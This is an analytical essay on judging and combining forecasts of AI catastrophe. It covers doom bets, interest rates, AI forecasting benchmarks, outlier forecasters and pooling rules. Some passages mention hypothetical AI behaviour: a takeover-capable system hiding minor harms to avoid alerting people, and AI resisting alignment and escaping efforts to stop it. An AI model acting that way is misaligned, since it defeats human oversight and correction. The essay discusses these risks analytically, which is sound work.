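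Group medians can be checked in a similar way, although they don't have to add up exactly. The XPT superforecasters' medians for a catastrophe by 2100 from AI, nuclear weapons, pathogens and other natural causes add up to 8.0%, close to their 9.05% for a catastrophe from any cause. Their medians for extinction are smaller and fit together less well. Those for the same four sources add up to 0.47%, less than half of the 1% for extinction from any cause. Some superforecasters may have had other dangers in mind, and others probably rounded.

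Whether two probabilities are coherent also depends on how the events are defined. The XPT counted an event as a catastrophe only if more than 10% of people died within five years. An extinction that took several decades might not count, so a forecaster could coherently give it a higher probability than a catastrophe.

### Paying the pessimist first

An ordinary bet on extinction can't reward the person who predicted it, but the person betting against it can pay in advance, while the money is still useful. In 2017, the economist Bryan Caplan gave Eliezer Yudkowsky $100. Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI had not ended the world by January 1, 2030.

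The bet is also a loan, so its price depends on interest rates. Suppose a pessimist receives *A* now and must repay *B* after *n* years if the world survives. At a real interest rate of *r*, the pessimist breaks even if the probability of doom is

*p* = 1 − *A*(1 + *r*)^*n* / *B*.

Yudkowsky's break-even probability was 50% with no interest and about 35% with interest at 2% a year above inflation. At 5.5% it was close to zero, because money growing at that rate doubles in 13 years. Someone who normally borrows on a credit card could accept these terms without expecting any catastrophe.

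Such bets are even less informative about small risks. A person who borrows $1,000 for ten years at 2% real interest should be willing to repay up to $1,219 if they see no chance of doom, $1,244 if they see a 2% chance, and $1,354 if they see a 10% chance. A 2% chance of doom therefore adds only about $25 to what the borrower would offer, and a lender would ask for about the same amount to cover a 2% chance that the borrower goes bankrupt. Larger loans could lead people to think more carefully, but they also make it more important that the borrower can repay if the world survives.

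### What interest rates might reveal

Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish applied similar reasoning to the whole economy in 2023. People who expect to die soon have less reason to save. So do people who expect AI to make them much richer, because an extra dollar will be worth less to them later. In both cases, borrowers have to offer higher interest rates to attract savings. A standard approximation for the real interest rate is

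*r* ≈ impatience + *h* + *θg*,

where *h* is the yearly chance of extinction, *g* is the expected growth of consumption, and *θ* measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Long-term real rates were low in early 2023. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish concluded that markets did not expect AI to cause either extinction or explosive growth within about 30 years, unless the markets were badly wrong.

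The formula also implies that interest rates can reveal only large risks. If everyone shared Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within a decade, rates should be at least one percentage point higher. The XPT experts' 3% by 2100 would add only about 0.04 points, too little to distinguish from ordinary movements in bond prices. Low rates are therefore evidence that investors don't share Hubinger's view, but they provide almost no evidence about whether investors would agree with the experts or the superforecasters.

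High interest rates would be hard to interpret too, because they could reflect hopes of rapid growth, fear of extinction, government borrowing or heavy investment in data centres. Expectations about AI could also lower rates if workers who feared for their jobs saved more, or if people wanted to own capital before machines replaced most labour.

Another objection is that well-informed pessimists may have little influence on interest rates. A trader who bets on higher rates profits only if other investors come to agree before the catastrophe. A pessimist could instead borrow money and spend it, but banks limit loans, and the debt would be ruinous if the pessimist were wrong. Interest rates may therefore mostly reflect the views of investors who have never thought seriously about extinction.

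### Smaller disasters as a ladder

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) covers disasters that kill anywhere from a thousand people to a tenth of humanity, so people may be able to check some of its forecasts fairly soon. Each week, AI models do their own web research and submit probabilities with short explanations. At launch, the models were GPT-6 Astra, Fable 5.1, Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro.

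The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the models' median forecasts from September 10 for an event that kills at least 10% of humanity.

| Deadline | Caused by AI | Any cause |
|---|---|---|
| Within 12 months | 0.01% | 0.04% |
| 2030 | 0.47% | 1.1% |
| 2050 | 6% | 8.5% |
| 2100 | 12.3% | 19% |

These figures pass the basic coherence tests, because they rise with the deadline and the risk from AI is always lower than the risk from any cause. But the models' estimates for 2050 range from 1.5% for Opus 5 to 7.5% for GPT-6 Astra. They are also generally higher than those of LEAP's experts, who gave 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100 on a similar question. The weekly updates may explain why Harford reported less than 5% for 2050 instead of 6%.

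Results at AIRO's lower thresholds could eventually show how well the models forecast AI accidents. Using those results to estimate the odds of a catastrophe requires an assumption about how quickly disasters become rarer as they get larger. Suppose AI disasters that kill at least 1,000 people happen once a decade, and the number that kill at least *x* people is proportional to *x*^(−*a*). A tenth of humanity is about 820 million people, or 820,000 times the 1,000-death threshold. If *a* is 0.5, a disaster at least that large has roughly a 0.1% chance of happening in a decade. If *a* is 1, the chance is about 1 in 820,000.

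Even a fairly long record would leave *a* uncertain. If 20 such disasters gave a best estimate of 0.7, the 95% interval would run from about 0.4 to 1.0. The predicted frequency of a catastrophe would differ by a factor of about 4,000 between the two ends of that interval.

LEAP's forecasts suggest that experts see catastrophes as more than larger accidents. In Wave 9, the Forecasting Research Institute found that the median expert gives a 62% chance of an event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median for a catastrophe with about 16 million times as many deaths by the same year is 2%. On the same kind of curve, the two medians imply that disasters become only about 40% rarer each time the death toll rises tenfold. If *a* were 0.5, the 62% would imply a catastrophe risk of about 0.02%, a hundredth of the experts' figure. Their concern about catastrophe probably comes from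 what they think very powerful AI could do, which may not be apparent from today's accidents.

If few small disasters occurred, that would not prove AI was safe, because a system capable of taking over might avoid minor harm that would alert people. Many small disasters could even lower the later risk if governments responded by restricting dangerous systems. AIRO's smaller events can also involve financial damage instead of deaths. One threshold is 100,000 deaths or $220 billion in damage, so an expensive cyberattack could reach it.

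### How good AI forecasters are

AI systems have recently become about as accurate as skilled human forecasters on short-run questions. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its benchmark. The leading system, from Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions from prediction platforms. But the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it had to extrapolate their performance to newer questions.

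Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that those superforecasters worked mostly alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although discussion and updating usually improve accuracy. It also notes that an earlier model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was shown, so some systems may mostly be copying human judgments. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the result, but both criticisms are fair.

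Metaculus ran a more direct comparison on new questions. It hid the forecasts of ten professionals from the AI systems (bots) and compared the professionals' combined forecasts with those of the ten best bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bot team's average score in each season. A negative score means the professionals did better.

| Season | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
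| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

To calculate this score for yes-or-no questions, Metaculus divides the bots' probability for the actual outcome by the professionals', takes the natural logarithm and multiplies by 100. A score of −20 means that the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did, while −0.26 means only 0.3% less. The differences in both 2026 seasons could easily be due to chance. In spring, for example, the 95% interval ran from −4.87 to 2.37. In summer, four of the ten individual professionals still beat every bot.

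De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, says an AI system can do in half an hour research that would take him a week. He works with Preseen, a company that builds such systems, but a year earlier he argued that AI could not compete with the best human forecasters. He still finds that AI forecasters are sometimes overconfident, misapply probability or miss connections.

These results make AIRO's forecasts worth considering, but the results come from questions that resolve within months. The models can also find published human forecasts when they search the web, so their agreement with a panel may not be independent evidence. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* says the best bots are roughly equal to the best humans, but warns that there is less evidence about long-term, society-wide or very strange events. Scott Alexander, who wrote the post, asked two AI forecasters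 how likely a US–China treaty to slow AI development, enforced by cryptographic checks on data centres, was, and they gave it 1% and 2.2%. Alexander, whose movement has put much of its money and energy into the idea of such a treaty, decided that the question was probably outside the range where AI forecasters are reliable.

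## How much weight an outlying forecaster deserves

People often dismiss outlying human forecasters because their forecasts are far from their own view, which is also why Alexander dismissed the AI forecasters' answer about the treaty. A fairer test shouldn't depend on the reader's own view.

Two academics have published some of the most extreme odds. Scribner lists Roman Yampolskiy's estimate as 99.99%, with no deadline. When Lex Fridman asked him in a 2024 podcast how likely superintelligent AI was to destroy human civilisation within a hundred years, he compared controlling such a system indefinitely to building a perpetual motion machine. The philosopher David Thorstad gave 0.00002%, or one in five million, for an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070. He was reviewing a report by Joe Carlsmith that divides the path to such a catastrophe into six steps.

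The AI experts in the XPT gave extinction by 2100 a median probability of 3%. Yampolskiy's estimate is much further from that median than Thorstad's in percentage points, but the two are about equally far from it in log-odds, at 5.5 and 5.2 units. The comparison is rough because the three figures cover different events and dates.

### When an outlier may know better

Someone who has watched an unreleased AI system misbehave has evidence that a forecasting panel lacks. Outsiders usually have to guess at such evidence from how insiders act, which is unreliable. In June 2025, the blogger Liam Robins cut his estimate by 40% because AI developers and senior officials seemed calm, which he took as a sign that they saw no serious danger (Robins 2025, *My P(doom) is 2.76%. Here's Why*). A government official replied that he greatly overestimated what top officials know. By August 2026, more than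 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had signed a statement calling for the US government to help pace AI development. Robins later called his earlier trust in insiders politically naive (Robins 2026, *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*).

Yampolskiy and Thorstad both rely on public arguments, so private information can't justify extra weight for either of them.

An outlying forecaster may also deserve extra weight for being independent of the others. *When is a crowd wise?* (2014) notes that people who see each other's predictions make more similar ones, which can make the group less accurate. It asks whether a group gains more from adding a highly skilled member or a less skilled one whose predictions are systematically different. If any two forecasters' errors have a correlation of *ρ*, averaging *n* equally accurate forecasters leaves a fraction *ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*n* of one person's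 error variance. With a correlation of 0.6, averaging 20 people removes 38% of the variance, and averaging a million removes only 40%. Adding another forecaster with the same assumptions therefore barely helps, but adding someone with unrelated errors may help even if those errors are larger.

In September 2026, 42 mathematicians who are Fellows of the Royal Society claimed this kind of independence. In their *Open Letter to Paul Nurse*, the society's president, they express "extreme concern" about the pace of AI development and state that none of them has any significant involvement with AI companies. Green (2026) argues in *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk* that mathematicians can see the speed of progress for themselves. This answers the suspicion that the alarm is company hype. But the 42 share a profession and have watched the same AI systems solve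 the same problems, so their views are not 42 independent observations. Their special evidence is also about how fast AI is improving, whereas the two sides of the adversarial collaboration mostly disagreed about what happens after powerful AI arrives.

### When a minority beats the majority

A minority can be right because it knows something the majority doesn't. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) presents a way to detect this. Most people asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania wrongly said yes. As in Prelec's truth serum, they were all also asked what share of people would give each answer. Those who said yes expected nearly everyone to agree, while those who said no, probably because they knew the capital is Harrisburg, expected to be outvoted. The paper's "surprisingly popular" method chooses the answer that gets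 more votes than people predicted, which here is no.

Suppose everyone knows that 90% of people would say yes if the true answer were yes, and 60% would if it were no. If both answers start out equally likely, someone who leans towards yes should give it a 60% chance and expect 78% of people to say yes. Someone who leans towards no should give yes a 20% chance and expect 66% to say yes. If the true answer is no, 60% of people say yes, and the average prediction is about 73%. No is therefore more popular than people predicted, which makes it the "surprisingly popular" answer as well as the correct one.

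Across 490 questions on state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices, the method made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. Sounding certain may be a poor reason to trust an outlier, since giving more weight to confident people would not have corrected the Philadelphia answer, where both sides were about equally sure.

The art questions are the most similar to forecasts of rare disasters. Expensive works are uncommon, so each judge sensibly leans towards a low price, but a vote counts this shared assumption once for every judge. For a work worth $100,000, the average art professional had a 30% chance of answering correctly, but the majority was right only 10% of the time. A panel of forecasters could underestimate AI risk in the same way if they all start from the assumption that the world usually continues as before.

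The method cannot show that a lone outlier is right, because it favours a minority's answer only when the minority is larger than people expect. Nobody knows a fact that settles the question of extinction in the way that knowing Harrisburg is the capital of Pennsylvania settles whether Philadelphia is. Prelec and colleagues also warn that when the available evidence is misleading, the answer that best fits it may be wrong. Rutchick, Ross and colleagues (2020), in *Does the “surprisingly popular” method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?*, tested the method on football games, basketball games and the 2018 US midterm elections. It did slightly better than other ways of combining forecasts when the forecasters had shown expertise on an objective test.

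The Philadelphia example suggests testing whether an outlier can predict and explain other people's answers. People who know that Harrisburg is the capital of Pennsylvania can usually predict that most others will say Philadelphia, and explain why. An outlier who is baffled by everyone else's odds may have missed something.

### Judging outside one's field

The philosopher Nathan Ballantyne calls it "epistemic trespassing" when experts judge questions in a field where they lack the necessary evidence or skills. Trespassers often overrate themselves, because they would need the missing knowledge to notice their mistakes.

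Almost everyone who forecasts AI catastrophe has to judge something outside their field. The question involves machine learning, computer security, economics, politics and philosophy, and Robins doubts that anyone can know enough about all of them. A machine learning professor who is sure that governments would step in is outside their field, and so is a philosopher who estimates how hard it is to train a safe system. It is therefore fairer to consider which steps of the argument a person is competent to judge than to accept or reject the whole forecast because of their job. Yampolskiy's background in computer science helps him judge whether anyone can control a superintelligent system, but it helps much less with whether companies and governments will build one.

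### Rewards for standing out

The economists Marco Ottaviani and Peter Norman Sørensen showed that when only the best forecaster wins, forecasters have a reason to exaggerate how much their views differ from the consensus. Suppose 20 commentators all think a market crash has a 5% chance, and those who predict the outcome correctly share 100 units of public attention. If all 20 predict no crash, each expects 0.95 × 100 / 20 = 4.75 units. If one of them switches to predicting a crash, that commentator expects 0.05 × 100 = 5 units, which is more attention for a prediction they still think has only a 5% chance of being right.

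Ottaviani and Sørensen also found that forecasters who want to appear well informed may instead move towards the consensus. A researcher who privately puts the risk at 40% might say 15% in public, while a podcaster with the same opinion might say 70%.

The consensus differs from one audience to another. Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, remarks that a 30% chance of extinction within five years is not an extreme position in some circles. *Stop talking about p(doom)*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the term "p(doom)" has become a signal of group membership. In such circles, a person can gain approval by giving a high number that would look reckless elsewhere. A sceptic can likewise gain approval from people who are tired of warnings by giving a very low number.

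### How selection produces outliers

People who think AI is very dangerous have more reason to work on the problem, and those who work on it have more reason to publish odds. Suppose 1,000 people study the arguments, and 100 of them conclude that the risk is 20% while 900 conclude that it is 0.5%. If half of the worried people and 5% of the others enter the field, there will be 50 worried and 45 unworried specialists. If 40% of the worried specialists and 20% of the unworried ones then publish a number, readers will see 20 high estimates and 9 low ones. Worried people make up 10% of those who studied the arguments, 53% of the specialists and 69% of those with a published number, although nobody has lied or exaggerated.

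Immediately after he received a Fields Medal in 2026, the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman announced that he would give up mathematical research for AI safety, partly because he feared that AI could kill everyone. Gowers, by contrast, says he had avoided thinking about extinction because he feared the moral responsibilities he would face if he came to believe in the danger. People who avoid the subject publish no odds, and some of them might have given high ones.

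Journalists then choose which numbers to repeat. An article about the range of opinion will usually quote both ends, so readers are more likely to hear about 99.99% than about 3%. This is a reason to give little weight to how many high or low estimates someone has come across. But it doesn't count against any particular estimate, because a person who entered the field out of worry may have been right to worry.

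### When a correct prediction is a bad sign

Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang's *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (2010) argues that an extreme prediction that comes true can be evidence of the forecaster's poor judgment, though it seems natural to trust that forecaster more. The paper draws on a mathematical model, two laboratory experiments and professional forecasts from the Wall Street Journal's survey of economists.

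Denrell (2013), in *"Experts" Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky*, reports that the analyst who correctly predicted six unusual outcomes, more than anyone else, had the worst record overall, missing the actual figures by 41.5% on average, compared with 17.4% for the others. The economist Sung Won Sohn was the most accurate in the last period after correctly predicting high inflation. He credited a visit to a Californian jeans maker that couldn't keep up with demand for its $250 jeans. According to Warwick Business School's *Those experts heralded for beating the odds were just lucky*, Sohn had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55 in the two previous periods. The data cover only three years, so they support the theory but don't prove that bold forecasters always do badly.

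NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball* quotes Fang's explanation that people who overreact to signals make more extreme predictions. Suppose inflation varies around 3% with a standard deviation of 1 point, and each forecaster sees a signal of it whose error has the same standard deviation. The best forecast is halfway between 3% and the signal, so a careful forecaster predicts more than 5% only when the signal is above 7%, which happens about 0.2% of the time. Someone who takes the signal at face value predicts more than 5% about 8% of the time. When inflation goes above 5%, most of the people who predicted it will be those who overreact.

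If 90 of 100 forecasters are careful and make a particular extreme prediction 2% of the time, and the other ten are reckless and make it 30% of the time, then on average 1.8 careful forecasters and 3 reckless ones will make it. If neither group can foresee the event, the proportions are the same when it happens, so 62.5% of those who were right are reckless, even though reckless forecasters are only 10% of the group.

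Most of the suspicion that a forecaster is reckless comes from making the prediction, and being right can reduce that suspicion if careful forecasters have some insight. For example, if careful forecasters predict the event 10% of the time when it is coming, nine of them and three reckless ones will be right, so only 25% of the forecasters who are right will be reckless.

A full record is far more informative than one success. Suppose each forecaster has had 20 independent opportunities to make such a prediction, and neither group has any insight. The table counts all their extreme predictions, including those that failed.

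| Extreme predictions in 20 opportunities | Chance that the forecaster is reckless |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% |
| 2 | 5.5% |
| 3 | 55% |
| 4 | 96% |

A reader who knows only that a forecaster's famous extreme prediction came true can't tell whether the forecaster is careful or reckless. The forecaster is almost certainly careful if that was their only extreme prediction, but almost certainly reckless if they also made three that failed and were forgotten.

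### Ren and Khoja's list

Richard Ren and Adam Khoja (2025), who work at the Center for AI Safety, give 34 probabilities with deadlines in *Predictions on AI (2026–2060)*. Many have detailed rules for what counts as a yes, which makes any failures hard to overlook. The probabilities run from 40% to 90% and average 72%, so the pair expect about 24 of the predictions to come true.

Ren and Khoja are outliers on catastrophe as well as on AI's abilities. They give an 80% chance that by 2060 historians will agree that humanity faced a more than 33% risk, between 2025 and 2055, of a catastrophe that would kill over 95% of people. If historians judge such risks accurately, Ren and Khoja must put the risk at no less than 0.8 × 33%, or about 26%. They attribute most of the risk to AI.

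Two of their predictions have reached their deadlines. SWE-Bench Verified is a test of whether AI can fix real software problems.

| Prediction | Deadline | Probability | Result | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI scores over 90% on SWE-Bench Verified | End of August 2026 | 85% | Yes | 0.02 |
| AI meaningfully outperforms most trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events | End of November 2026 | 60% | Disputable | 0.16 if yes, 0.36 if no |

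Anthropic reported a score above 90% on SWE-Bench Verified for its Mythos preview in April 2026. The forecasting question is harder to judge. AI systems have roughly matched the best human forecasters in recent tests, so they should beat most trained ones, which favours a yes. But those tests weren't limited to geopolitics, and the systems' lead over a typical trained forecaster may not be large enough to count as "meaningful". Ren and Khoja were also betting against Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that this would take at least a decade, and they have clearly been closer to the truth on that.

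Another of their predictions already looks less extreme than it did. They gave a 70% chance that people or AI would solve at least four of the seven Millennium Prize Problems by 2040, while LEAP's median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or help solve just one more. Three of the seven now have solutions. But Ren and Khoja admit that their questions are strongly correlated, so a run of successes may confirm only their single assumption that AI would improve quickly, and would not confirm the 26%.

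### Forecasts that change with dates attached

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, publishes and regularly revises its forecasters' dates for major AI milestones. In mid-2026, Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was less than two and a half years away. LEAP's experts expected a somewhat weaker form of AGI around the 2050s, so Kokotajlo is an outlier on timing.

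The group also estimates that AI has progressed at 70% to 90% of the speed in its own scenario, *AI 2027*, and says its biggest error was expecting the public to pay more attention to AI by now. An earlier version of its model predicted superhuman AI programmers by December 2028. One of the forecasters, Eli Lifland, instead published a median of 2030 to allow for unknown mistakes in the model, and he now thinks the later date looks more accurate.

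The grading has weaknesses. The group has dropped some older predictions from the comparison, and one member suggested that it perhaps should have left out public attention, the measure on which it did worst. That is defensible because public attention doesn't drive AI's abilities, but choosing what to count after seeing the results makes a record less trustworthy. The group also now says its dates assume development goes as fast as technically possible, although its earlier material implied that it had allowed for slowdowns. Readers therefore can't compare the old and new dates directly.

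### How 2.76% became 17.42%

Robins means both of his estimates seriously, though they may look like parodies of false precision, and he says he is not confident in either. He built them from a list of claims by Liron Shapira, who hosts a debate show about AI risk. Anyone who doubts that AI will cause doom should accept at least one of the claims.

The 2026 version multiplies eight probabilities: that AGI arrives soon (95%), goes far beyond human intelligence (99%), can be a physical threat (99%), does not become moral as it gets smarter (85%), tries to take over (75%), resists attempts to align it with human goals (80%), escapes efforts to stop it (70%) and does not spare humanity (99%). The product is 32.9%. Futures in which AI is not hostile but things still go badly add another 9.3%, for a total of 42.22%.

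The 2025 version used the same structure and reached 30.63%. Robins then multiplied this by 0.75 because earlier predictions of doom had failed, by 0.2 because superforecasters gave low odds, and by 0.6 because insiders seemed calm, which brought it down to 2.76%. He called these multipliers Bayes factors but applied them to the probability instead of the odds, which would have given 3.8%. Multiplying the probability directly means that even a person who was certain of doom would end up at 9%.

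Within two weeks he had revised the estimate to 3.38%. He also moved from 3% to 8% during a recorded conversation, according to the notes to Shapira's *His P(Doom) Doubles at the End*. The decimal places come from the multiplication and don't mean that his opinion is stable to a hundredth of a percentage point.

To reach 17.42%, Robins dropped the three factors and gave 60% weight to the superforecasters' median of 0.88% and 40% to his own estimate of 42.22%. If he had kept the old factors, the new stages would have produced 3.8%, so new evidence explains only about 0.4 points of the 14-point increase. He acknowledges that most of the rise comes from the change of method and that the 60% is largely arbitrary. Applying the same weights to log-odds would give about 5%. The two inputs also describe different outcomes. The superforecasters were forecasting the death of at least 10% of humanity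 by 2050, while Robins counts some bad futures without mass death.

Multiplying the probabilities of several stages can also produce very low estimates. Six stages at about 7.6% each would give Thorstad's 0.00002%. Bates, in *Dissolving AI Risk*, treats each stage's probability as uncertain and argues that one low stage is enough to make the product low. Suppose each of six stages is equally likely to have a probability of 10% or 90%. About two-thirds of the combinations then give a risk of 0.07% or less, but the right figure to report is the average over all of them, 1.6%.

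### An informed outsider without a number

Gowers, a Fields medallist, agreed to join the scientific advisory panel of Tsimerman's new AI safety institute. He says he is not an expert, is less worried than Tsimerman, and doesn't know how worried he should be. In his October essay he tries to get more people to take the problem seriously, but he doesn't argue for a particular position because he is "far too uncertain".

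His most useful idea for judging outsiders is that arguments come in layers. The bottom layer contains the objections that occur to people when they first hear about a problem, the next the standard replies, and the one after that the replies to those replies. In January 2025, Gowers recorded a three-hour conversation with Yudkowsky that was never released. Gowers now thinks he offered little more than bottom-layer arguments, such as the claim that AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill anyone.

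An outsider of either kind can use this test. A sceptic who says people could just unplug a dangerous system should know the reply that the system might have copied itself to many computers. A pessimist who says a smarter species always displaces a weaker one should know that people design and select AI systems, whereas the weaker species did not design or select its rival. Passing the test shows that a person knows the debate, not that their odds are right. Gowers's essay is also not independent evidence, because he says it repeats many arguments from a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares.

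### The same tests for high and low odds

The same four tests apply to high and low outliers. The forecast should name an event and a date, and it should come with reasoning that other people can follow and change. The forecaster should have published other predictions that could be shown to be wrong. The odds should allow for a mistake in the reasoning.

The last test is the hardest for anyone near 0% or 100% to pass. If each man's reasoning has a 1% chance of being wrong, and the risk is 10% if it is wrong, Yampolskiy's estimate should fall to about 99.1% and Thorstad's should rise to about 0.1%. Their published estimates are much closer to 100% and 0% than that.

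| Forecaster | Event and date | Reasoning others can change | Predictions that can fail in public | Room for error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yampolskiy, 99.99% | Often missing when quoted | Partly | None with this estimate | No |
| Thorstad, 0.00002% | Yes | Yes, in six steps | None with this estimate | No |
| Ren and Khoja | Yes | Little | Yes, two now due | Yes |
| AI Futures Project | Yes | Yes, a public model | Yes, but the grading has changed | Yes |
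| Robins, 17.42% | Partly | Yes, in stages | None with this estimate | Yes |
| Gowers, no number | Event only | Yes | None | Yes |

Yampolskiy's and Thorstad's figures therefore deserve little weight as probabilities, though readers can still learn from their arguments. Thorstad's definitions and reasoning are better than Yampolskiy's, so readers can more easily find the step where they disagree. The AI Futures Project and Ren and Khoja have earned some extra weight on how fast AI will improve, but much less on whether it will cause a catastrophe. Robins deserves credit for showing his work, which lets readers see that most of the rise in his estimate comes from a change of method.

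Gowers is uncertain and gives no number, so a survey of published odds would leave him out, along with everyone else who has studied the question and doesn't feel able to answer it. His uncertainty shouldn't count as an estimate of 50%, or of a low risk.

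## Combining odds that differ by orders of magnitude

A reader who has decided how far to trust each forecaster still needs a rule for combining the probabilities into one number. When forecasts are close together, the choice of rule hardly matters. For 2%, 3% and 5%, the three most common rules give 3.3%, 3% and 3.1%. Forecasts of AI catastrophe are often so far apart that the same three rules give very different answers.

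### Three rules and five forecasters

For *n* forecasters with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, the rules are:

- **Arithmetic mean:** (*p*₁ + … + *p*ₙ) / *n*.
- **Median:** the middle forecast, or the point halfway between the two middle forecasts if *n* is even.
- **Geometric mean of odds:** convert each probability to odds, *o*ᵢ = *p*ᵢ / (1 − *p*ᵢ), calculate *O* = (*o*₁ × … × *o*ₙ)^(1/*n*), and convert back with *O* / (1 + *O*). This is the same as averaging the log-odds.

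The first row of the table applies them to five forecasters who give 0.01%, 0.4%, 3%, 20% and 95%. The other rows show what happens when one forecaster leaves or gives a more extreme probability.

| Forecasts | Arithmetic mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 23.7% | 3% | 3.5% |
| Without the 95% | 5.9% | 1.7% | 0.7% |
| Without the 0.01% | 29.6% | 11.5% | 13.5% |
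| One in a trillion instead of 0.01% | 23.7% | 3% | 0.09% |
| Zero instead of 0.01% | 23.7% | 3% | 0% |
| All but one in a trillion instead of 95% | 24.7% | 3% | 83% |

The forecaster at 95% contributes four-fifths of the arithmetic mean. Even if the other four all said zero, the mean would be 19%. A very low forecast has no comparable influence, because changing it from 0.01% to one in a trillion lowers the mean by only 0.002 percentage points.

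The geometric mean is sensitive to extreme forecasts in both directions. Each time the lowest forecaster divides their odds by a thousand, the pooled odds fall by a factor of about four. A single forecast of zero makes the pooled odds zero, and if another forecaster says 100%, the geometric mean is undefined. The XPT's answers on extinction from AI include seven zeros, so anyone taking their geometric mean has to replace the zeros with some small number. In the example, replacing a zero with one in a million gives 1.4%, while one in a billion gives 0.36%.

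None of this affects the median, but the median leaves out information. It would still be 3% if the two highest forecasts were 4% and 5% instead of 20% and 95%. It can also jump when there are wide gaps between the forecasts near the middle, as the second and third rows show.

### Adding up the routes to a catastrophe

Two forecasters each give AI a 10% chance of causing extinction. One attributes 9% to people misusing AI and 1% to an AI takeover, and the other reverses those figures. The arithmetic mean is 5% for each route, and the total is still 10%.

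With three or more outcomes, the geometric method takes the geometric mean of the forecasters' probabilities for each outcome, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. Here this gives 3.1% for each route and 93.8% for survival, so the total risk is 6.2%, although both forecasters said 10%. Elkin and Pettigrew (2025), in *Opinion Pooling*, show the same effect with forecasts of heavy rain, light rain and no rain. An organiser could therefore lower a geometric estimate of extinction by asking about separate routes, provided the forecasters disagree about which one is most dangerous.

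The arithmetic mean avoids this because the pooled probability of an event depends only on the probabilities people gave for that event. *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (Dietrich and List, 2014) describes a theorem about this property from the early 1980s. If there are more than two possible outcomes, arithmetic means with fixed weights are the only rules that have the property and also return the shared probabilities when everyone agrees.

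Each forecaster's weight has to be the same for every event, or the combined probabilities may not add up to 100%. This is inconvenient for a subject that spans several fields, because a reader might want to trust a security specialist on misuse and a machine learning researcher on takeover. If the first forecaster above is the security specialist and the second is the researcher, trusting each on their own field gives 9% for misuse, 9% for takeover and 90% for survival, a total of 108%.

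### Updating before or after pooling

The geometric mean of odds has a different advantage. It gives the same result whether forecasters update on new evidence before or after pooling their forecasts, provided they agree on how strong the evidence is. Suppose all five agree that the evidence is ten times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it is not. The geometric mean then gives 26% in either order, while the arithmetic mean gives 40% if they update first and 76% if they pool first.

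Genest proved in *A Characterization Theorem* that, under certain technical conditions, only geometric pooling always gives the same result whether shared evidence is applied before or after pooling. The median does this for a single yes-or-no event, because shared evidence doesn't change how the forecasters rank, but medians for several outcomes may not add up to 100%. Dietrich and List point out that if the order matters, someone can influence the result by choosing when to release information. In this example, a person who wanted a high arithmetic mean would release the information after the survey had closed.

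Elkin and Pettigrew doubt that this is a serious defect of the arithmetic mean. They argue that when evidence arrives, forecasters who expected it should gain weight. If each forecaster's weight is multiplied by the probability they gave to the evidence, the arithmetic mean also gives the same answer in both orders. The weight of the forecaster at 95% then rises from 20% to 61%, and the result is 76%. So the choice between 40% and 76% depends on whether one piece of evidence should shift that much weight to the most worried forecaster.

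The geometric mean's advantage also depends on everyone agreeing about how strong the evidence is. The two sides of the adversarial collaboration disagreed about this even for their best crux.

*Combining Probability Distributions* (Genest and Zidek, 1986) reviews and classifies the solutions that statisticians had proposed for pooling expert opinion. No rule that produces a single probability can have every attractive property. Elkin and Pettigrew explain the conflict with four requirements. A rule should keep any opinion that everyone shares, pool each event without regard to the others, give the same result whether people update before or after pooling, and not simply copy one person. Only arithmetic means with fixed weights meet the first two requirements. They meet the third only if one person has all the weight, which violates the fourth.

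### What kind of disagreement it is

Dietrich and List consider the arithmetic mean a fair procedure but a poor way to combine evidence, and they prefer the geometric mean when everyone has the same information. *Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for the arithmetic mean. If one expert says 1% and another says 10%, the arithmetic mean is 5.5% and the geometric mean of odds gives 3.2%. If exactly one of the experts is right, and each is equally likely to be right, the correct probability is 5.5%.

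The geometric mean makes more sense when each forecast is an imperfect reading of the same evidence. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* describes it as an average of the experts' evidence. The disagreement about AI seems to be only partly of this kind. Forecasters do misjudge the strength of shared evidence, but the two sides of the adversarial collaboration also had different beliefs about how the world works, and averaging their evidence does not produce a view that either side would recognise. Combining the two groups' forecasts of 0.12% and 20% gives 10% with the arithmetic mean and 1.7% with the geometric mean of odds.

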